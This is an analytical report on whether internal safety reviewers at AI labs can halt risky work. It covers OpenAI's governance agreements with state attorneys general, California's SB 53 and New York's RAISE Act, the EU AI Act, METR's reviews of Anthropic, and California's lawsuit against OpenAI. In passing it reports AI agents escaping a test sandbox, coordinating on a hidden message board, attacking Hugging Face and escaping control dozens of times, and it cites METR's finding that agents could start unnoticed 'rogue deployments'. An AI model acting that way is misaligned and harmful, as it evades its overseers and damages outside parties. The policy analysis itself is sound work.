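1. The group's conclusion reaches someone who can stop the work. The evidence is moderate. Warnings or requests failed to get through, or may have, before Bard's launch, the attack on Hugging Face and the loss of Columbia. These cases show that poor communication can defeat a group, but not that good communication is enough.
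2. The group's head is as senior as the executives who want to go ahead. The evidence is moderate and comes mainly from banks, where cautious companies may also have been more likely to appoint powerful risk managers.
3. The group can measure what worries it. The evidence is weak to moderate. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 after poor results on two evaluations, but released the flattering version of GPT-4o when its testers had only an impression to offer. Both decisions come from one company.
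4. The group reports to someone other than the executive responsible for the product. The evidence is weak to moderate. The bank index combines independence with rank, so it can't show what independence adds, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 after putting its safety teams under a research executive.
5. Employees would leave or refuse to work if managers ignored the group. There is strong evidence from 2023 that such a threat can reverse a decision, but only weak evidence that employees would make it on behalf of a risk group.
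6. Internal auditors check the company's risk management and report to the board. The evidence is weak. Studies in other industries are favourable, but frontier developers have barely tried it.
7. An independent board makes the final decision on internal deployment. There is no direct evidence, because no frontier developer is known to have set one up.

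## Do law and outside reviewers make internal groups harder to ignore?

Executives control most of what gives a risk group influence. They choose its head and decide whom it reports to, and they can reverse both decisions. Outsiders can make the group harder to ignore if they have a right to ask what it advised. A chief executive who rejects a warning risks little beyond upsetting the reviewer if no outsider will ever hear about it, but needs a reason they would be willing to defend in public if a state attorney general might ask about it next quarter.

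The attorney general doesn't have to ask often to influence companies, because the possibility of being asked can affect what they do. But outsiders need enough knowledge to ask the right question and the power to act on a bad answer, and most of the arrangements in force by December 2026 provide only part of this.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, set conditions for not objecting to the change. Several of these conditions protect the board's Safety and Security Committee.

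In the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The business must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security, and the attorney general gets a copy. When directors decide such matters, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. On paper, the committee has more power than its chair, Zico Kolter, had described when he said it could request delays.

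OpenAI must also tell the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter. Disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer have no comparable protection if their company wants to reduce their powers.

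Delaware's terms, set out in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025), overlap with California's. Both states require at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Delaware's attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance. The attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she believed the measures put safety first and that she would sue if she had to.

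The California agreement sets no fixed penalty. It also does not expressly require OpenAI to report what the committee decides, so an attorney general who wanted to know whether managers had rejected the committee's advice would have to ask, which he could do at a quarterly meeting. He may hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to examine transactions such as a change of control. He would have to pay for an expert to assess whether a model was safe.

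The best evidence that the committee has used its power is Kolter's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. In 2025 he had declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever halted a release. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, he testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

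This is unusually direct evidence that a review body changed release dates at a frontier developer. It doesn't include which models the committee delayed, for how long, or how much the delays hurt the company. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays did little harm. Still, Kolter testified about something he had declined to discuss in an interview, and his answer revealed nothing that would help an attacker.

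Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. The committee's right to see everything is less useful if its members don't have time to read it. As of September, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Paul Christiano has since joined that board, which would meet the requirement if he does not also join the company's board.

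### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, how it uses outside assessors, and how its internal governance ensures that these processes are carried out.

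SB 53 leaves almost everything else to the company. If the company's framework says that a safety committee must approve every release, a chief executive who releases a model over the committee's objection puts the company in breach of the law, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework says that the chief executive decides after hearing the committee's advice, the same override is legal. The law therefore creates no powers for the group but makes its written powers enforceable, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to write down as few as possible.

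OpenAI may have responded in this way. In February 2026 the watchdog Midas Project accused the company of breaking its safety commitments by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) noted that those commitments were by then legally binding. In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice.

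Not For Private Gain calls the second document a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The second document omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging thresholds and safeguards. If only this document counts as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, the company could bypass the group without breaching its duty to comply with its framework.

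One innocent explanation is that a company regulated in two places may want a single document that covers both sets of requirements. OpenAI has also kept the older framework and used it for Astra. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state could therefore still object if OpenAI advertised the advisory group's review but skipped it, though this protects the group only while OpenAI keeps advertising the review.

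Two other duties help reviewers more directly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so managers can't remove a reviewer's powers from the framework without disclosing the change. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. This gives the office some view of models that may never go on sale, though the summary would not necessarily include any disagreement with its conclusions.

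The duty to report accidents is narrow. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the attack on Hugging Face. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but not during an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. One could argue that OpenAI's evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, not deception. Even so, a reviewer would have found it hard to argue to her managers that the law required a report.

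California has since begun to set rules for outsiders who could check companies' claims. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9. One sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The other requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing certain audits after that. OpenAI supported both bills. A software trade association objected that California was setting its own standards before national and international ones were ready.

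Newsom's administration wants to go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations for baseline standards written by the state, mandatory independent testing throughout training and deployment, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of this is law yet. If it were, an internal reviewer could cite a standard that her own managers had not written.

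### New York, Europe and Washington

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and elsewhere say California lets companies design their own safety practices while the state checks their claims. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

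Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to assign responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation. This includes responsibility for overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and challenging the managers, and checking that the whole process works, for example through internal audit. The companies must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. No such rule applied when OpenAI's Superalignment team repeatedly lost arguments over computing power.

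Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the AI Act, the law behind the code, still requires a company that doesn't sign to show in some other way that it manages these risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine such companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $30 billion in revenue, 3% would be $900 million, enough to affect a launch decision. But a regulator would have to show that the resources were inadequate, and nobody has settled how much computing power a safety team needs.

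No general federal law appears to require developers to test a model before releasing it. The office of California governor Gavin Newsom calls the federal approach voluntary. Newsom is a political opponent of President Trump, but OpenAI implied much the same in September when it urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements. In June 2026, the White House got OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models, but those interventions gave the companies' own reviewers no new rights, and officials could reverse them just as quickly.

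| Arrangement | What it requires of internal groups | Penalty | What remains up to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agreement with California | The board committee keeps its power to halt a release | None fixed; disputes go to court | Whether the committee uses the power, and what it discloses |
| SB 53 | The company follows the governance practices in its own framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Whether a review body exists or can block anything |
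| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Similar to SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Signatories assign responsibility for risk and provide resources | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million | Whether to sign, and much of what counts as enough |
| Federal government | No general requirement | None | Testing before release |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

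Officials with the right to ask questions may not understand the answers, so outside evaluators have to supply some of the expertise. In May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

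METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that was not public, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any particular redactions. METR had seen some of the nonpublic evidence through other work and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. Unlike blacked-out text, such omissions are not visible to readers.

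Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had a similar fault. METR said it understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. In a November 5 assessment based on access to Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

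Anthropic gave its clearest answers in its share filings. It admitted there that it had once recognised a significant acceleration only after the fact, which fits METR's criticism. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It did not credit METR's findings, but they may have influenced the announcement, since Anthropic decided what to redact and so must have known them before publication.

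These reviews help test the capture argument, which predicts that internal reviewers will see less risk than outsiders who have the same evidence. METR twice found Anthropic's reports too reassuring on the same subject. This gives the argument some support, but it covers only one company and one kind of risk, and Anthropic's own staff may also have objected to the drafts. Any analyst who objected in August would have had the support of a respected outside organisation by November.

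Outside warnings are also easy to set aside. METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without anyone at the company knowing. METR had published this by June. OpenAI's agents had been using their hidden message board since May, and the company kept testing them until they attacked Hugging Face in July. METR's finding was too general to identify which server to inspect. It was still a reason to take odd behaviour seriously, but it does not seem to have had that effect.

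METR also works with the companies' permission. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require the developer to give them internal data. Anthropic deserves credit for giving access to an organisation that had already criticised it, but a company that expected a worse verdict could refuse access.

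### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A court can order a company to hand over what an outside evaluator can only request. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack on Hugging Face and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on November 16.

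The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control of its experiments, then used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The case relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which are older than SB 53 and don't depend on what a company chose to put in its framework.

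Internal warnings play only a small part in the case so far. In the introduction to its complaint, the state quotes current and former employees on the general danger of losing control of AI, but does not cite a reviewer who told managers to stop the test. The state may not have seen a record of such a warning. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

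The most relevant piece of internal advice to have become public was given at OpenAI. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's own disclosures show that on June 27 its responders traced odd behaviour by agents to the evaluation but advised that the test could go on. If that is the whole story, managers did not override the responders, who saw the problem and judged it tolerable, and a law making their advice binding would not have changed the outcome.

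The fines California is seeking from OpenAI are unlikely to deter it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants. It also reports that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If a judge counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. However, the state could count violations differently, and it also wants any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to change how OpenAI works. The order could matter most to internal reviewers, because a manager who ignored them might then be violating it.

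### Warnings that nobody writes down

Lawsuits could also make reviewers less useful. If an analyst writes that a test might let agents escape, an attorney general can later quote her. The company's lawyers may suggest that she raise such concerns by phone, or send them through the legal department to try to keep them confidential. Her warning then reaches fewer people, and the analyst who reviews the next test can't find it. OpenAI's staff had trouble connecting warning signs in 2026 even without this obstacle.

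The responders' advice of June 27 recorded a judgement that turned out badly, and critics now use it as evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the attack. This could give others in the same position a reason to write less down. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has told its reviewers to stop writing things down, but such an instruction would probably not be put in writing.

Keeping quiet has legal risks too. California accuses OpenAI of having "ignored or missed" the signs, so under the state's theory, showing that nobody noticed them would not help the company. A company may look careless if it has no record of considering a danger. A reviewer's warning and a thoughtful reply are evidence that it took care, even if its decision proved wrong.

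Legislators could strengthen that second incentive by requiring companies to keep the records. SB 53 already requires a developer that redacts a published safety document to keep the redacted information for five years. Extending that requirement to the advice of review bodies would let an investigator see what a group had said without making the advice public. People could still have the real discussion by phone, but an empty file for a high-stakes launch would itself be suspicious.

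### Whom a reviewer may tell

Confidentiality rules limit what reviewers can tell outsiders who might support them. A case reported in October 2026 shows how hard it is to judge where that limit should be. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for sharing confidential details. It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, while Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, thought the company had explained too little.

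OpenAI's position is reasonable but incomplete. Details of a model's weaknesses can help attackers, and details of its training can help rivals. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence for the same reasons. Achiam's complaint is about the effect on everyone else. If reviewers know that three colleagues lost their jobs but not what those colleagues disclosed, cautious reviewers may stop discussing even harmless matters with outside researchers.

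Whether the law would protect a reviewer in this position depends largely on whom she told. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes most members of an internal risk group. A developer may not use a contract to stop such an employee from giving information to the attorney general, a federal authority, her own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate the problem, and may not punish her for doing so. She is protected only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

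Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The law firm Steptoe notes that directors and officers must hear about the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly. Employees who sue and win can recover their lawyers' fees. In the European Union, whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

METR, journalists and researchers at other companies are not on California's list, so SB 53 would not protect a reviewer who showed METR an alarming test result without permission, even if METR was best able to understand it. The law also sets a high standard of danger. An OpenAI employee who saw agents using a message board in May 2026 would have struggled to argue that this already threatened more than 50 lives or $1 billion of property. Other California law protects employees who report lawbreaking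 to the government, but the agents' behaviour may not have looked like lawbreaking until July.

OpenAI's confidentiality rules could not lawfully stop the three researchers from taking their information to California's attorney general if they had reasonable cause. SB 53 probably did not protect them if they gave it to a friend at another laboratory. The attorney general could ask OpenAI which they did, without publishing any secrets, at one of the quarterly meetings the company has already agreed to.
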